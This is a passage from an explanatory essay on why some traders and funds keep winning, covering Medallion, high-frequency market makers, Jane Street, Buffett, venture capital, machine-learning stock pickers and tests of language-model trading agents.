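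The options also lowered taxes. Medallion generally holds investments only briefly, sometimes for seconds, and American law taxes short-term gains at a higher rate. The fund's owners held the option itself for more than a year and reported its gains as long-term. The Internal Revenue Service objected. Fox Business' *James Simons, Robert Mercer, others at Renaissance to pay* reports that the owners agreed in 2021 to pay as much as $7 billion. Simons paid another $670 million over a separate tax on dividends. Accounting Today's *Hedge fund founder to pay IRS billions in back taxes* reports that Medallion investors who had not served on the board had to pay 80% of the additional tax on short-term gains, plus interest.

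The tax case is a reason to discount what the owners kept, though some critics use it to discount the whole record. Fox Business notes that the case doesn't change the fund's historic returns, because those are calculated before the investors' taxes. The extra borrowing did raise the returns, but it would have magnified the losses of a manager without an edge.

### What the firm sells to outsiders

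Medallion's owners keep it near $10 billion to protect its returns. Renaissance has offered outsiders other funds instead, mainly the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund (RIEF) and Renaissance Institutional Diversified Alpha (RIDA). Institutional Investor's *Renaissance Continues to Surge* (2025) reports that RIEF alone managed nearly $36 billion at the start of 2020. The table compares the three funds in years for which all three have public figures. Medallion's returns for 2016 and 2018 come from Zuckerman and are after fees.

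| Year | Medallion | RIEF | RIDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 35.6% | 21.5% | 10.7% |
| 2018 | 40% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| 2024 | 30% | 22.7% | 15.6% |

The outside funds have had respectable years and some very bad ones. According to investingLive, RIEF lost 17% and RIDA lost 13% in March 2020 alone. That spring, Medallion was up 24% for the year to date, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Renaissance's $10 Billion Medallion Fund Gains 24% Year to Date*.

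This contrast is the best evidence about which parts of Renaissance's skill matter. The firm runs all three funds, with access to the same computers, much of the same data and many of the same people. Yet the outside funds perform roughly like other good hedge funds. Their strategies differ from Medallion's, and they hold their positions much longer, which allows them to invest more money. A fund that holds each position a hundred times as long makes a hundredth as many bets, so by Grinold's rule its ratio is a tenth as high if its accuracy is the same. Medallion's recent ratio of 6 would fall to about 0.6, which is good but not extraordinary.

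A less flattering reason for the difference could be that the employees own Medallion, which gives them an incentive to use their best ideas there. But those ideas would probably not have worked with $36 billion anyway, because a signal that predicts prices over the next two days is of little use to a fund so large that its trades take weeks.

Rekenthaler concludes that Medallion stands alone, since neither its competitors nor Renaissance's other funds have matched it. He treats it as a single piece of evidence about markets, which seems right for claims about investing as a whole. LeCompte similarly holds that Medallion refutes market efficiency only for the kind of trading it does, which involves thousands of short-term positions. Medallion's record does not show that anyone can predict where the stock market will be in five years or which companies will succeed.

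### Results since 2018

Fewer figures are available for the years after Zuckerman's table ends. Press reports put Medallion's return for 2020 at 76%, when the outside funds lost heavily. For 2024, Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Tech and Two Sigma lead 2024 quant gains* cites Zuckerman for a return of 30% on about $12 billion. It is unclear whether the 30% is before or after fees. If it is after the usual fees, the gross return was about 59%, near the bottom of the range for 2010 to 2018. If it is before fees, 2024 was Medallion's weakest year since 1989.

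News about "Renaissance" is often about its outside funds, such as RIEF and RIDA, rather than Medallion. Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*, from November 2026, refers to a 6% gain by RIEF, which was then up 12.3% for the year. RIDA had gained 4.6% in October and 22.4% for the year. No comparable figure for Medallion has come out. The outside funds did well that October relative to their rivals, but a year earlier they had done badly in October and recovered in November, when RIEF rose 12.65%, as Taub (2025) reports in *Renaissance's Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November*. Such swings are normal for funds of this kind and are almost no evidence of how Medallion is performing.

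In 2020 Harvey expected competitors to work out Medallion's methods eventually, as machine learning spread and trading became cheaper. The fund's 2024 return suggests that they had not fully done so by that year, but we can't tell whether they had started to without knowing whether the return is gross or net.

### Brilliance or organization

Jim Simons's early trading record makes it doubtful that his genius explains Medallion's success. Simons, a distinguished geometer who had broken codes for the American government, left academic mathematics in 1978 to trade. For about ten years his results were uneven, with some large losses, and Medallion itself lost 4% after fees in 1989. Its run of high returns began in 1990, after the mathematician Elwyn Berlekamp had helped rebuild its trading system around short-term trades, and it gained about 55% that year.

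Berlekamp left soon afterward, and Simons handed over to Brown and Mercer in 2010. Returns stayed high after both changes. If the results had depended on one person's judgment, at least one of these changes should have hurt them. Renaissance may still have needed several exceptional people at any time and been good at replacing them. But such talent was clearly not enough, because the funds Renaissance runs for outside investors draw on the same people and have not matched Medallion's returns. Fortune also reports that many competitors tried to copy Medallion and failed.

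*The Medallion Fund Skepticism and a Failure to Comprehend* (Calvello, 2020) argues that the record baffled Cornell because he assumed that investing is essentially a human activity. There is some truth in this. People at Renaissance chose the data and wrote the code, and computers then made a huge number of decisions that were each barely better than chance. Nobody at the firm can predict a price with unusual accuracy by looking at a chart. The firm's few hundred people and their computers produced the record together.

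An early start must have helped too. Renaissance had clean intraday prices when few others did, and its early profits paid for more data and better staff. The first firms to search systematically probably found profitable patterns easily, judging by what Chen and colleagues' mechanical search of old company accounts turned up.

Medallion's profits, as listed in Zuckerman's table, grew while rivals bought the same data and faster computers. If the early start were the main explanation for its success, those profits should have shrunk. From 2002 to 2005 Medallion earned about 51% a year before fees on roughly $5 billion, or $2.6 billion a year. From 2010 to 2018 it averaged 72% on roughly $10 billion, or about $7.1 billion a year. Larger markets explain some of the increase, and heavier borrowing may explain more. Even so, the most successful fund in the world in 2005 seems to have been missing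 large profits that much the same firm later found a way to earn.

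## Other persistent winners and where their advantage comes from

Besides Medallion, some high-speed trading firms almost never have a losing day, Warren Buffett beat the stock market for decades, and certain venture capital firms keep backing start-ups that succeed. But lasting profit is evidence of headroom in judgment only if judgment produced it. A trader can also keep winning because she is faster than her rivals, borrows more cheaply, hears about deals they don't, or breaks the rules.

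### High-frequency traders

Virtu Financial is an American market maker, a firm that offers to buy and sell the same security at the same time. If it buys a share at $20.00 and sells it at $20.01, it keeps the one-cent difference, called the spread. Fortune (2015) reports that over five years, Virtu had a trading loss on only one day out of 1,238. These results exclude what the firm spent on staff and technology.

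If daily results follow a bell curve, Virtu's one loss in 1,238 days means that its average daily income was about three times the daily volatility of that income. That is an annual Sharpe ratio of around 50, compared with about 2 for Medallion. On the skill chain for markets, Virtu would be more than 50 steps above an equally volatile firm that only broke even, but this is not good evidence that market making is several times as deep as chess.

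Most of this steadiness comes from the kind of business Virtu runs. Virtu earns the spread by letting other people trade immediately, and millions of tiny payments add up to a steady income, as they do for a supermarket. In early 2014 it made about 3.2 million trades a day, and roughly half of them earned nothing or lost money. If its wins and losses were independent and equally large, winning 50.1% of its trades would have been enough to make losing days that rare.

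A market maker's main danger is trading with somebody who has newer information, so speed matters. If the price of a contract on the British stock index jumps, market makers' offers to sell individual British shares are briefly too cheap. Other traders race to buy at the old prices while the market makers race to cancel their offers, and whoever is fastest wins without needing an opinion about any company.

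Ordinary market data record only successful orders, so they show who won these races but not who lost. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) identified both by using 2.2 billion messages between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange from 43 days in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. There was about one race a minute in the shares of each of the hundred largest companies. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of both the wins and the losses.

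A person takes about a fifth of a second to react, at least 20,000 times as long as a typical race. Machines are therefore already far faster than people, and they are close to a physical limit, because light travels only about three kilometers in 10 millionths of a second. But the races are worth a modest amount of money. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the average race is worth half of the smallest step by which a price can move, and that all such races in the world's stock markets are worth around $5 billion a year, less than the $7.6 billion that Medallion alone made in 2018.

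Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2019) give evidence in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* that speed causes the profits. They measured how quickly each firm reacts and found that differences in relative speed explain large differences in trading performance. Some firms paid for a faster connection inside the exchange's building, and those that moved up the speed ranking as a result later performed better. A firm might improve its software at the same time, but comparing firms before and after an upgrade is still more convincing than comparing fast firms with slow ones.

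In an earlier study, Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko found that high-frequency traders had a median Sharpe ratio of 4.5 in August 2010 and that their profits persisted over time. According to an early draft of *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, the share of industry revenue going to a few firms did not decline over five years, and new entrants were usually slower, earned less and were more likely to leave. The advantage depends on being faster than rivals, although by most tests for persistence it would look like enormous skill. If every firm doubled its speed, none would gain on the others.

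### Jane Street

Some market makers also make large bets of their own. Jane Street, an American firm that trades mainly with its own money, had record net trading revenue of $16.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to *罕见爆仓，华尔街巨头巨亏1000亿，发生了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays Reuters. That is about twice what Medallion made in all of 2018, though Jane Street's figure is before staff pay and other costs.

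Part of Jane Street's business requires little forecasting. It is one of the largest dealers in exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade on an exchange like a company's. Suppose a fund's shares trade at $100.05 while the securities behind each share cost $100. An approved dealer can buy the securities, swap them with the fund's provider for new shares, and sell those for a gain of 5 cents each. Ordinary investors have no right to make the swap.

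Other parts of the business are much riskier. Jane Street lost $15 billion in July 2026, its first losing month in a decade, as Fortune's *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (2026) reports. Much of the loss came from its stake in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had borrowed heavily to bet on AI companies' shares. Jane Street also lost money on Asian shares unrelated to AI. In a memo to staff cited by 华尔街见闻's *“AI股神”爆仓拖累，Jane Street7月巨亏150亿，十年来首次单月亏损！*, the firm said most of the losses came from the same group of trades that had done very well in the second quarter. So some of its recent revenue was a reward for taking risks that had not yet caused losses, and ten years without a losing month were weaker evidence of good judgment than they appeared.

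Even after the loss, both Chinese reports put Jane Street's net trading revenue at more than $40 billion, but one gives the period as 2026 to mid-August and the other as the previous twelve months. The twelve-month period seems more likely, because otherwise the firm would have had to earn about $39 billion between April and mid-August, excluding July. That is more than twice what it earned in its record first quarter.

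The investment firm Citadel, the biggest winner from the July episode, may not have needed a better forecast than anyone else's. Situational Awareness had to sell quickly, and Citadel bought most of its shares at a discount of about 10%. Citadel's main fund had gained roughly 0.45% that month before the deal and finished July up 5.9%, 凤凰网 reports. Citadel took a risk by buying during a crash, but its main advantage was having the money and being able to act within days. It profited from the kind of forced selling that Shleifer and Vishny described.

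In an interim order of July 2025, India's market regulator, SEBI, alleged that Jane Street had profited in yet another way, by manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. In a simplified example of such a strategy, a trader buys $100 million of bank shares in the morning, which raises the index by 1%. While prices are higher, she takes positions in options that will gain $7 million if the index falls by 1%. In the afternoon she sells the shares, and the index falls back. She loses about $1 million on the shares and makes $7 million on the options. The strategy works only where it is easier to trade a large amount of options than of the shares, as it was in India.

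SEBI puts the unlawful gains at 48.4 billion rupees, or about $503 million. Jane Street denies manipulation, and in 2025 it described the trades as ordinary index arbitrage, which means buying an index where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. Its lawyer told the appeals tribunal that the bank shares rose while the firm was selling them (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). The firm also argues that earlier investigations by SEBI and the exchange found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026).

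The lawyer's point seems weak on its own, since the shares might have risen further without Jane Street's selling. But every large order moves prices, so SEBI can't win just by showing that the firm's trades did, and the dispute is about why the firm made them.

The tribunal has not yet ruled on that question. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that on October 21, 2026 the tribunal reserved its decision on a narrower one, whether SEBI must give Jane Street more trading records for its defense. SEBI lifted a temporary trading ban after the firm deposited the disputed money, but as of early October Jane Street had not resumed trading in India. The disputed sum is about 3% of the firm's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, so even if SEBI is right about all of it, manipulation in India would explain little of the firm's success.

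### Warren Buffett

Warren Buffett is the usual example of a person who beat the market by judgment. Frazzini, Kabiller and Pedersen, in *Buffett's Alpha* (2018), studied the shares of his company, Berkshire Hathaway, from 1976 to 2017. The shares returned 18.6 percentage points a year more than Treasury bills, compared with 7.5 points for the market, and had a Sharpe ratio of 0.79, compared with 0.49.

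Berkshire's alpha has a t-statistic of about 4 when adjusted only for exposure to the market. That is close to what the luckiest of 100,000 unskilled funds would achieve, so the case against luck is weaker than it is for Medallion. Still, far fewer than 100,000 investors have records that long. Buffett had also beaten the market by a wide margin in the partnerships he ran before 1970, so the later record is partly a new test of a manager who already looked good.

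*Buffett's Alpha* attributes much of Warren Buffett's record at Berkshire Hathaway to borrowing and to the kind of shares he chose. Berkshire held an estimated $1.70 of investments for every dollar of its own money. A good part of the other 70 cents came from its insurance companies, which collect premiums long before they pay claims and can invest the money in the meantime. On average, this money cost Berkshire about 3 percentage points a year less than the interest rate on short-term US Treasury bills, so Berkshire could have made about $3 a year on every $100 just by putting it into those bills.

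Buffett tended to buy safe, high-quality shares, which moved less than the market and belonged to profitable, stable companies. Such shares have done better than their risk would suggest. When Frazzini and colleagues adjusted for this, the remaining alpha was no longer statistically significant. They also used mechanical rules to build a portfolio of the same kinds of shares, with similar borrowing, and it performed about as well as Berkshire.

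Buffett may still have added something beyond these preferences. Even with forty years of data, the typical error in Berkshire's estimated alpha is about 3 percentage points a year, so a true alpha of 5 points could easily fail a test of statistical significance. The mechanical portfolio also benefits from hindsight, because researchers designed it knowing which kinds of shares had done well, while Buffett had to choose his in advance.

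The usual reply, which the paper largely accepts, is that choosing such shares decades before researchers documented their returns was itself a skill. This seems right, although the idea of buying them was not entirely new. Buffett's teacher Benjamin Graham had published advice on buying sound companies cheaply in 1934, and in 1972 Black, Jensen and Scholes reported that low-risk shares earned more than theory predicted. Much of what Buffett needed to know had been published, but most professionals either didn't believe it or couldn't act on it.

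One reason they couldn't is that the method sometimes does very badly. From mid-1998 to early 2000, Berkshire's shares lost 44% while the market gained 32%. An ordinary fund manager with that record would have lost many clients and had to sell investments to repay them. Berkshire's shareholders could sell their shares to other investors, but they couldn't take money out of the company. Buffett's record is therefore good evidence that typical professionals left simple, lasting profits uncollected. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could forecast far better than he did, because patience and cheap financing produced part of his returns.

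### Hedge funds and venture capital

Hedge funds choose whether to report their results to databases, so researchers studying persistence have to guess what happened to those that stop. Some stop because they are failing, and others because they already manage as much money as they want. Outdated prices can also make a single gain look like persistence. If a fund's loans rise by 6% in value but rarely trade, the fund may report a gain of 3% in one period and 3% in the next.

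Jagannathan, Malakhov and Novikov, in *Do Hot Hands Exist among Hedge Fund Managers?* (2010), tried to correct for both problems and compared each fund with others of the same style. They found significant persistence among the best funds and little among the worst, roughly the reverse of what Carhart found for mutual funds. A likely reason is that successful hedge funds often refuse new money, whereas managers in Berk and Green's model accept it until their alpha is gone. This is fairly good evidence that some managers have a lasting advantage, but it doesn't show whether they forecast better or have some other advantage, such as better terms from their lenders.

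Persistence is stronger in private markets, where funds buy companies that don't trade on an exchange. *Has Persistence Persisted in Private Equity?*, by Harris, Jenkinson, Kaplan and Stucke, studied American buyout funds, which take over established companies, and venture capital funds, which invest in start-ups. Firms whose last fund did well tended to do well with the next. But a firm usually raises its next fund years before the last one has sold its companies, so investors must decide based on interim results. When performance was measured using only the results available at that time, persistence mostly disappeared among buyout funds but remained among venture capital funds.

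In venture capital, unlike the stock market, the seller cares who the buyer is. Anyone can buy Microsoft shares at the market price, but the founder of a promising start-up chooses among investors, and a famous investor brings customers and recruits as well as money. *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?* (Hsu, 2004) found that founders were about three times as likely to accept an offer from a firm with a strong reputation, and sold shares to such firms at a discount of 10% to 14%.

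Early luck can therefore last. Suppose two venture capitalists are equally good judges of start-ups, and one happens to back a company that becomes famous. The best founders now call her first, so her next fund does better too. Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2020) found in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* that venture capital firms whose first ten investments included more companies that went public also did better afterward, though the effect faded. These firms showed no lasting ability to pick the right industries at the right time, but their early success let them join larger groups of investors and later rounds of funding. This evidence doesn't rule out that some of the best firms are also better judges of founders.

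### What greater intelligence could buy or replace

Most persistent winners have several advantages at once. The table lists where each advantage seems to matter most.

| Source of advantage | Clearest examples |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Medallion, and Buffett in part |
| Speed | Virtu and other high-frequency traders |
| Cheap or patient funding | Berkshire Hathaway, Medallion |
| Access | Leading venture capital firms, dealers in exchange-traded funds |
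| Rule-breaking | Jane Street in India, if SEBI is right |

Only prediction improves directly with intelligence, and of these winners Medallion offers by far the strongest evidence that prediction can improve a great deal. Speed can mostly be bought, since a newcomer can rent space next to the exchange and buy the same equipment. Better engineering might still save a millionth of a second, but a forecaster who expects the index to jump in ten seconds could buy the shares before the race to trade on it begins.

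Good forecasts can also attract cheap funding after a while, as they did for Medallion. A slower strategy like Buffett's would take much longer to show results that convince lenders, so an investor using it would need backers who can't withdraw their money, or an insurance company to provide funding.

Access to deals is probably the hardest advantage to replace. A newcomer with excellent judgment could outbid a famous venture capital firm, but the higher price would reduce her profit. She could also look for good founders whom the famous firms ignore, which would test her judgment. Otherwise she has to build a reputation, and it often takes a decade to find out whether an investor chose start-ups well.

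The hedge fund SAC Capital had one of the best records in its industry before it pleaded guilty to insider trading in 2013. Tests based on returns would count profits from insider trading as alpha, so a long and statistically impressive record can't by itself show that a trader was good at forecasting. A more intelligent trader could probably also find more ways to break the rules and hide the violations better.

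## What machine traders reveal about missed profit

A program that picks shares from public data has no inside contacts and no patient shareholders. If it beats professional managers, it has probably made better use of information that they had too. Researchers can use such programs to estimate how much profit professionals miss, although small mistakes in testing the programs can create large imaginary profits.

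### An AI analyst for 3,300 funds

*An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks* (Walsh, 2025) describes the largest test of this kind. Ed deHaan, Suzie Noh and Chanseok Lee of Stanford and Miao Liu of Boston College had a program adjust the holdings of about 3,300 American stock funds every quarter from 1990 to 2020. The managers' own alpha averaged $2.8 million a quarter. The program added another $17.1 million and beat 93% of the managers.

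The program is a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts stocks with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company is worth less than $1 billion and whether trading in its shares has recently picked up. It forecasts a stock's return as the average return that past stocks with the same answers went on to earn. A single tree picks up many chance patterns in the data, and averaging trees built from different random parts of the data reduces the effect of those patterns.

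Each year the researchers retrained the program on all the data since 1980, according to CXO Advisory's *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* (2025). The data covered 170 variables, including company accounts, interest rates and analysts' forecasts. Every quarter the program sorted stocks into ten groups by expected return and swapped a fund's weaker holdings for similar stocks that looked better. It sold especially bad holdings and put the money into an index fund. About half of a typical portfolio changed. The next quarter, the program started again from the manager's actual holdings.

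The program's gain comes to about $5.7 million a month per fund. A fund at the 99th percentile added $7.8 million a month by Berk and van Binsbergen's measure. The two studies use different benchmarks, but the program seems to have brought an average fund close to the best human-run funds.

The program relied mostly on simple variables, such as company size and trading volume, combined in complicated ways. Some of the gain also came from not picking stocks. McKenna reports in *This Stanford professor built a ‘Terminator’ AI fund manager* that when the program chose whole portfolios by itself, it put an average of 42% into index funds. Many managers apparently had no good reason to prefer some of the shares they held to the market as a whole.

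DeHaan and his colleagues treat the $17.1 million a quarter that managers left uncollected as a measure of cost. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, traders do research until more of it would no longer pay, which implies that collecting the money would have cost at least as much. The average fund charged only $3.6 million a quarter in fees, so its manager could not have paid for the work.

Another explanation is that managers didn't know the money was there. DeHaan thinks an investment firm could have done the same analysis before AI by hiring enough mathematically trained staff. That seems doubtful for the early years, because the statistician Leo Breiman introduced random forests only in 2001, so a manager in 1990 could not have bought this program. Under either explanation, professionals fell well short of what public data allowed, whether they were sensibly economizing or failing to see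 an opportunity.

### Why the real gain would have been smaller

The simulation assumes that each fund is the only one using the program. Noh and deHaan both accept that the advantage would shrink if many investors used it. If it didn't shrink, 1,500 of the funds using the program at the same time would expect to gain about $100 billion a year, at $17.1 million a quarter each. That is roughly what French estimated investors spent in 2006 trying to beat the American stock market. By Sharpe's arithmetic, other active investors would have to lose the whole sum. The funds would also be buying many of the same shares, which would raise the prices they paid.

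Hindsight is another problem with such backtests, which simulate how a strategy would have done in the past. A program that "trades" in 1987 using a predictor published in 2008 benefits from later research. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time Machine Learning in the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, avoided this problem by forming more than 18,000 signals mechanically from company accounts. The table compares their results for 1987 to 2019 with those of an earlier study by Gu, Kelly and Xiu, who used published predictors. The returns are for long-short portfolios based on the forecasts, before trading costs.

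| | Published predictors | Mechanical signals |
|---|---|---|
| Return per month, same amount in every stock | 3.27% | 0.95% |
| Sharpe ratio | 2.45 | 1.02 |
| Return per month, more in larger companies | 2.12% | 0.40% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.35 | 0.30 |

Li and colleagues also ran their own program on the published predictors, and it returned more than 3.5% a month, so the gap comes from the choice of predictors, not a weaker program. After trading costs, the mechanical signals returned 0.73% and 0.25% a month. Among large companies, the results were at best marginally significant.

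This objection is less damaging to deHaan's result because investors in 1990 knew that company size and trading volume might matter. But a researcher who chooses a random forest today already knows that such methods have done well on stock data.

Plain errors are also common. Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025), in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, studied a random-forest strategy that had seemed to earn an alpha of 1.54% a month. They traced its advantage over older methods to look-ahead bias, meaning the program had used information from after the date of its trades. Santos, DeMiguel and colleagues (2026) posted a notice of a similar error in their code for *Machine Learning and Fund Characteristics Help to Select Mutual Funds*. The investment adviser IFA reports that correcting it cut the random forest's total abnormal return for 1991–2020 from 78% to about 35%. DeHaan and his colleagues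 spent a year looking for mistakes of this kind and found none.

The direction of deHaan's result is easier to believe than its size. The direction agrees with Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann's search of old company accounts, which also found profits that professionals had missed. For large companies, where big funds have to invest most of their money, Li and colleagues' results suggest that the missed profit was much smaller.

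### Hedge funds that use AI

Real funds have to pay trading costs and can't look ahead. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, studied American hedge funds whose strategy descriptions mention AI techniques for predicting prices. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) summarizes their results. Before 2017, these funds beat other hedge funds by about 50 basis points a month, or roughly 6% a year. After that, they had no measurable lead. Early adopters of AI lost their advantage too, so weaker newcomers don't explain the decline.

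The comparison shows that funds labeled as AI funds stopped doing better than funds without the label, not that machine learning stopped working. Many hedge funds probably adopted similar methods without calling themselves AI funds, and Medallion had built its trading on machine learning decades earlier. By the paradox of skill, the AI funds' lead would disappear if everyone's forecasts became equally good.

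A comparison within firms is more favorable to AI. AI-driven funds beat other funds run by the same adviser by about 35 basis points a month, and differences between firms in staff quality or borrowing costs can't explain that gap. If the figure is an average over the whole period, though, much of the gap may come from the years before 2017.

The labeled funds are also a small and unusual part of the industry. They held about $12 billion in 2024, about the same as Medallion alone. Most follow macro strategies, betting on broad assets such as currencies and government bonds. There are far fewer of these assets than there are company shares, so by Grinold's rule a macro fund needs more accurate forecasts to get equally steady results.

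It is still unclear whether AI makes funds trade alike. In the 2026 version of the paper, returns of AI-driven funds had an average pairwise correlation of 0.02, compared with 0.12 for other funds. The abstract of an earlier draft, *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (2025), reported the opposite, so neither result deserves much weight yet.

Chatbots have given some hedge funds a newer advantage. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, had ChatGPT read the conference calls in which companies discuss their results with analysts. They measured how much ChatGPT's conclusions helped explain each fund's trading, beyond what ordinary financial data could explain. After ChatGPT's launch, hedge funds at the 75th percentile of this measure earned abnormal returns 2 to 4 percentage points a year higher than funds at the 25th.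 Other investment companies gained nothing measurable. Funds that had already hired AI specialists benefited most, which suggests that the tool complemented expertise.

The measure only infers that a fund used ChatGPT. A fund with excellent human readers of conference calls might score highly without using it at all. Sheng and colleagues estimate that 21% of hedge funds had adopted generative AI in 2022, which seems high, since ChatGPT came out at the end of that November and programmers had only had access to an earlier version since March. But a survey of fund managers supports the measure, and its link to returns grew stronger after the launch, which a permanent difference in talent wouldn't explain. The advantage could still fade, as the earlier one did.

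### How much of a manager's work is routine

*Mimicking Finance* (Cohen, Lu and Nguyen, 2026) tested whether a fairly simple neural network could predict fund managers' trades. The network was trained on five years of a fund's trades, along with data on the companies and the economy. For the following two years, it predicted whether the manager would buy more of each stock, sell some, or change the holding by less than 1%. Across 1,706 American stock funds, it was right 71% of the time. Always guessing the manager's most common action was right 52% of the time, so the network made about 40% fewer mistakes.

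A program that can copy a manager's trades does not necessarily beat her, but the more predictable trades did turn out to be worse. Managers whose trades were hardest to predict outperformed those whose trades were easiest to predict by a total of 0.79% over the next four quarters. The gap was wider for individual stocks. The fifth of stocks in which managers' trades were hardest to predict beat the fifth in which they were easiest to predict by an annualized 4.2 percentage points over the next quarter. Adjusting for known kinds of risk hardly changed this. Predictability alone would not have shown that the decisions were poor, since a strong chess player's moves are often predictable because they are obviously correct.

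Experience seems to make managers more routine. Cohen and colleagues found that managers with long careers or several funds were easier to predict, while those with more of their own money in the fund were harder to predict. So the typical professional trades partly by habit, and those habits don't seem to make much money. This fits deHaan's finding that a program could improve most portfolios. The Cohen results are weaker evidence about the best managers, whose valuable decisions may be the ones the network got wrong.

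### Language models as traders

People have also started letting large language models, the technology behind chatbots, trade for them. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested six models on the shares of 56 large American companies in 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. After every fifth trading day, each model received prices, indicators and recent headlines, and replied once with its orders.

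None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The average was −2.3% a year, and the plausible range extended just above zero. Wang also replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same industry. The models' decisions ranked on average at the 54th percentile of these random versions, compared with the 50th expected if the models had no skill.

The models favored companies with good news, but they earned as much when given no headlines or headlines about the wrong company. They also traded much like nervous amateurs in the crash of 2020, cutting their shareholdings from 69% of their money at the market's peak in February to 14% at the bottom in March. By the end of June, after most of the recovery, they had only 42% in shares.

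Wang also shows how easily such a test can produce a false edge. If a company announces good results at 16:05, five minutes after the market closes, its shares may open higher the next morning. A backtest that matches headlines to prices by date would let the program buy at the 16:00 price using the 16:05 news. A simple rule for trading on headlines looked very profitable when Wang tested it this way, but lost money when he used the minute of publication and the next opening price.

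Memory has a similar effect. A language model may have read about 2022 during training, so a test on that year partly measures recall. Wang checked this by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how shares had moved, without giving it any data. In a companion study, *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026), he gave the model only a company's ticker and the dates, and asked which way the share price would react to an earnings announcement.

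| Test | Result with the flaw | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for trading on headlines, gain per trade | 0.32% (matched by date) | −0.07% (matched by minute) |
| Correlation between the model's guesses and share price moves | 0.69 (before its training data ended) | 0.25 (after) |
| Correct guesses about reactions to earnings | 59.2% (before) | 53.3% (after) |

The companion study tested models in two situations where a careful reader of the news might still profit. The models traded before 598 earnings announcements and after 409 sharp price falls on bad news. No model beat the simplest strategy in either case. Before earnings, the models mostly bought, and did about as well as buying every time. After bad news, a trader based on Google's Gemini treated almost every fall as an overreaction and bought 96% of the time.

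These tests rule out a large edge more convincingly than a small one. The alpha from a single run typically has an error of about 7 percentage points a year, so it would have to be around 14% to count as significant. Wang's runs contain 9,101 buys and sells, half of which came out ahead. Even if they were all independent, a hit rate like Medallion's reported 50.75% would be hard to distinguish from luck. The 53.3% figure for earnings is also inconclusive, because it would take more than 900 announcements to distinguish that rate from a coin toss.

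The models were also far from the best available. They ranged from Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B to mid-size commercial models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although OpenAI and Anthropic had released the much stronger GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 before Wang's test period ended. Asking for one reply a week to a page of ready-made indicators is also a poor use of any model. A fairer test would let a strong model spend months collecting data and writing programs to search it, as Renaissance's researchers did. A firm that found this profitable would have good reason to keep it secret.

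### Trading agents in use

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups of agents that traded for customers. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded memecoins (cryptocurrencies that started as jokes) for 21 days. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, and the median account lost about half its money. In the second, several hundred agents traded contracts that follow the prices of cryptocurrencies and other assets, mostly with simulated money at real prices. Over four days in August 2026, they made a profit on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary individual traders on the same exchange.

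Most of these agents ran on Alibaba's Qwen models, and some of their mistakes were elementary. They borrowed as heavily in volatile markets as in calm ones. They also chose nearly half of their trades from a short list of big movers on their screen, compared with about 9% if they had chosen at random. Poor results from such traders are weak evidence of how predictable prices are.

Barton and colleagues then gave 416 of the recorded situations to several leading models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. This is the best evidence here that a stronger model doesn't help by itself. But 416 cases are far too few to detect a small edge, and the models saw only the information the original system had supplied. Even a brilliant trader might not do noticeably better if they had to bet on the next two hours using only that information.

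Good results can be just as uninformative. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading system that uses language models as analysts. Its simulated account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. But the account held about ten stocks that had recently risen a lot. At one point it had fallen 26.8% from its peak, compared with 6.3% for the fund, and its Sharpe ratio was lower than the fund's. The period was also much too short to distinguish skill from luck, because even a manager with an excellent information ratio of 1 would have an expected t-statistic of only about 0.7 after five and a half months.

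The language models did not contribute to the gain. The system ran on its backup settings throughout, so all the account's recorded trades followed fixed rules.

Many published results on trading agents lack basic safeguards. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 systems that researchers had tested. Only 47 of the reports gave trading costs, and only 50 described a test that kept later data out of the training period. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* reports a positive record that is still short, but it is more interesting because the AI system made its forecasts before the prices moved.

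### Forecasting contests

AI has done better at forecasting events than these trading records suggest. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, in September 2026 (AFP, 2026, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*).

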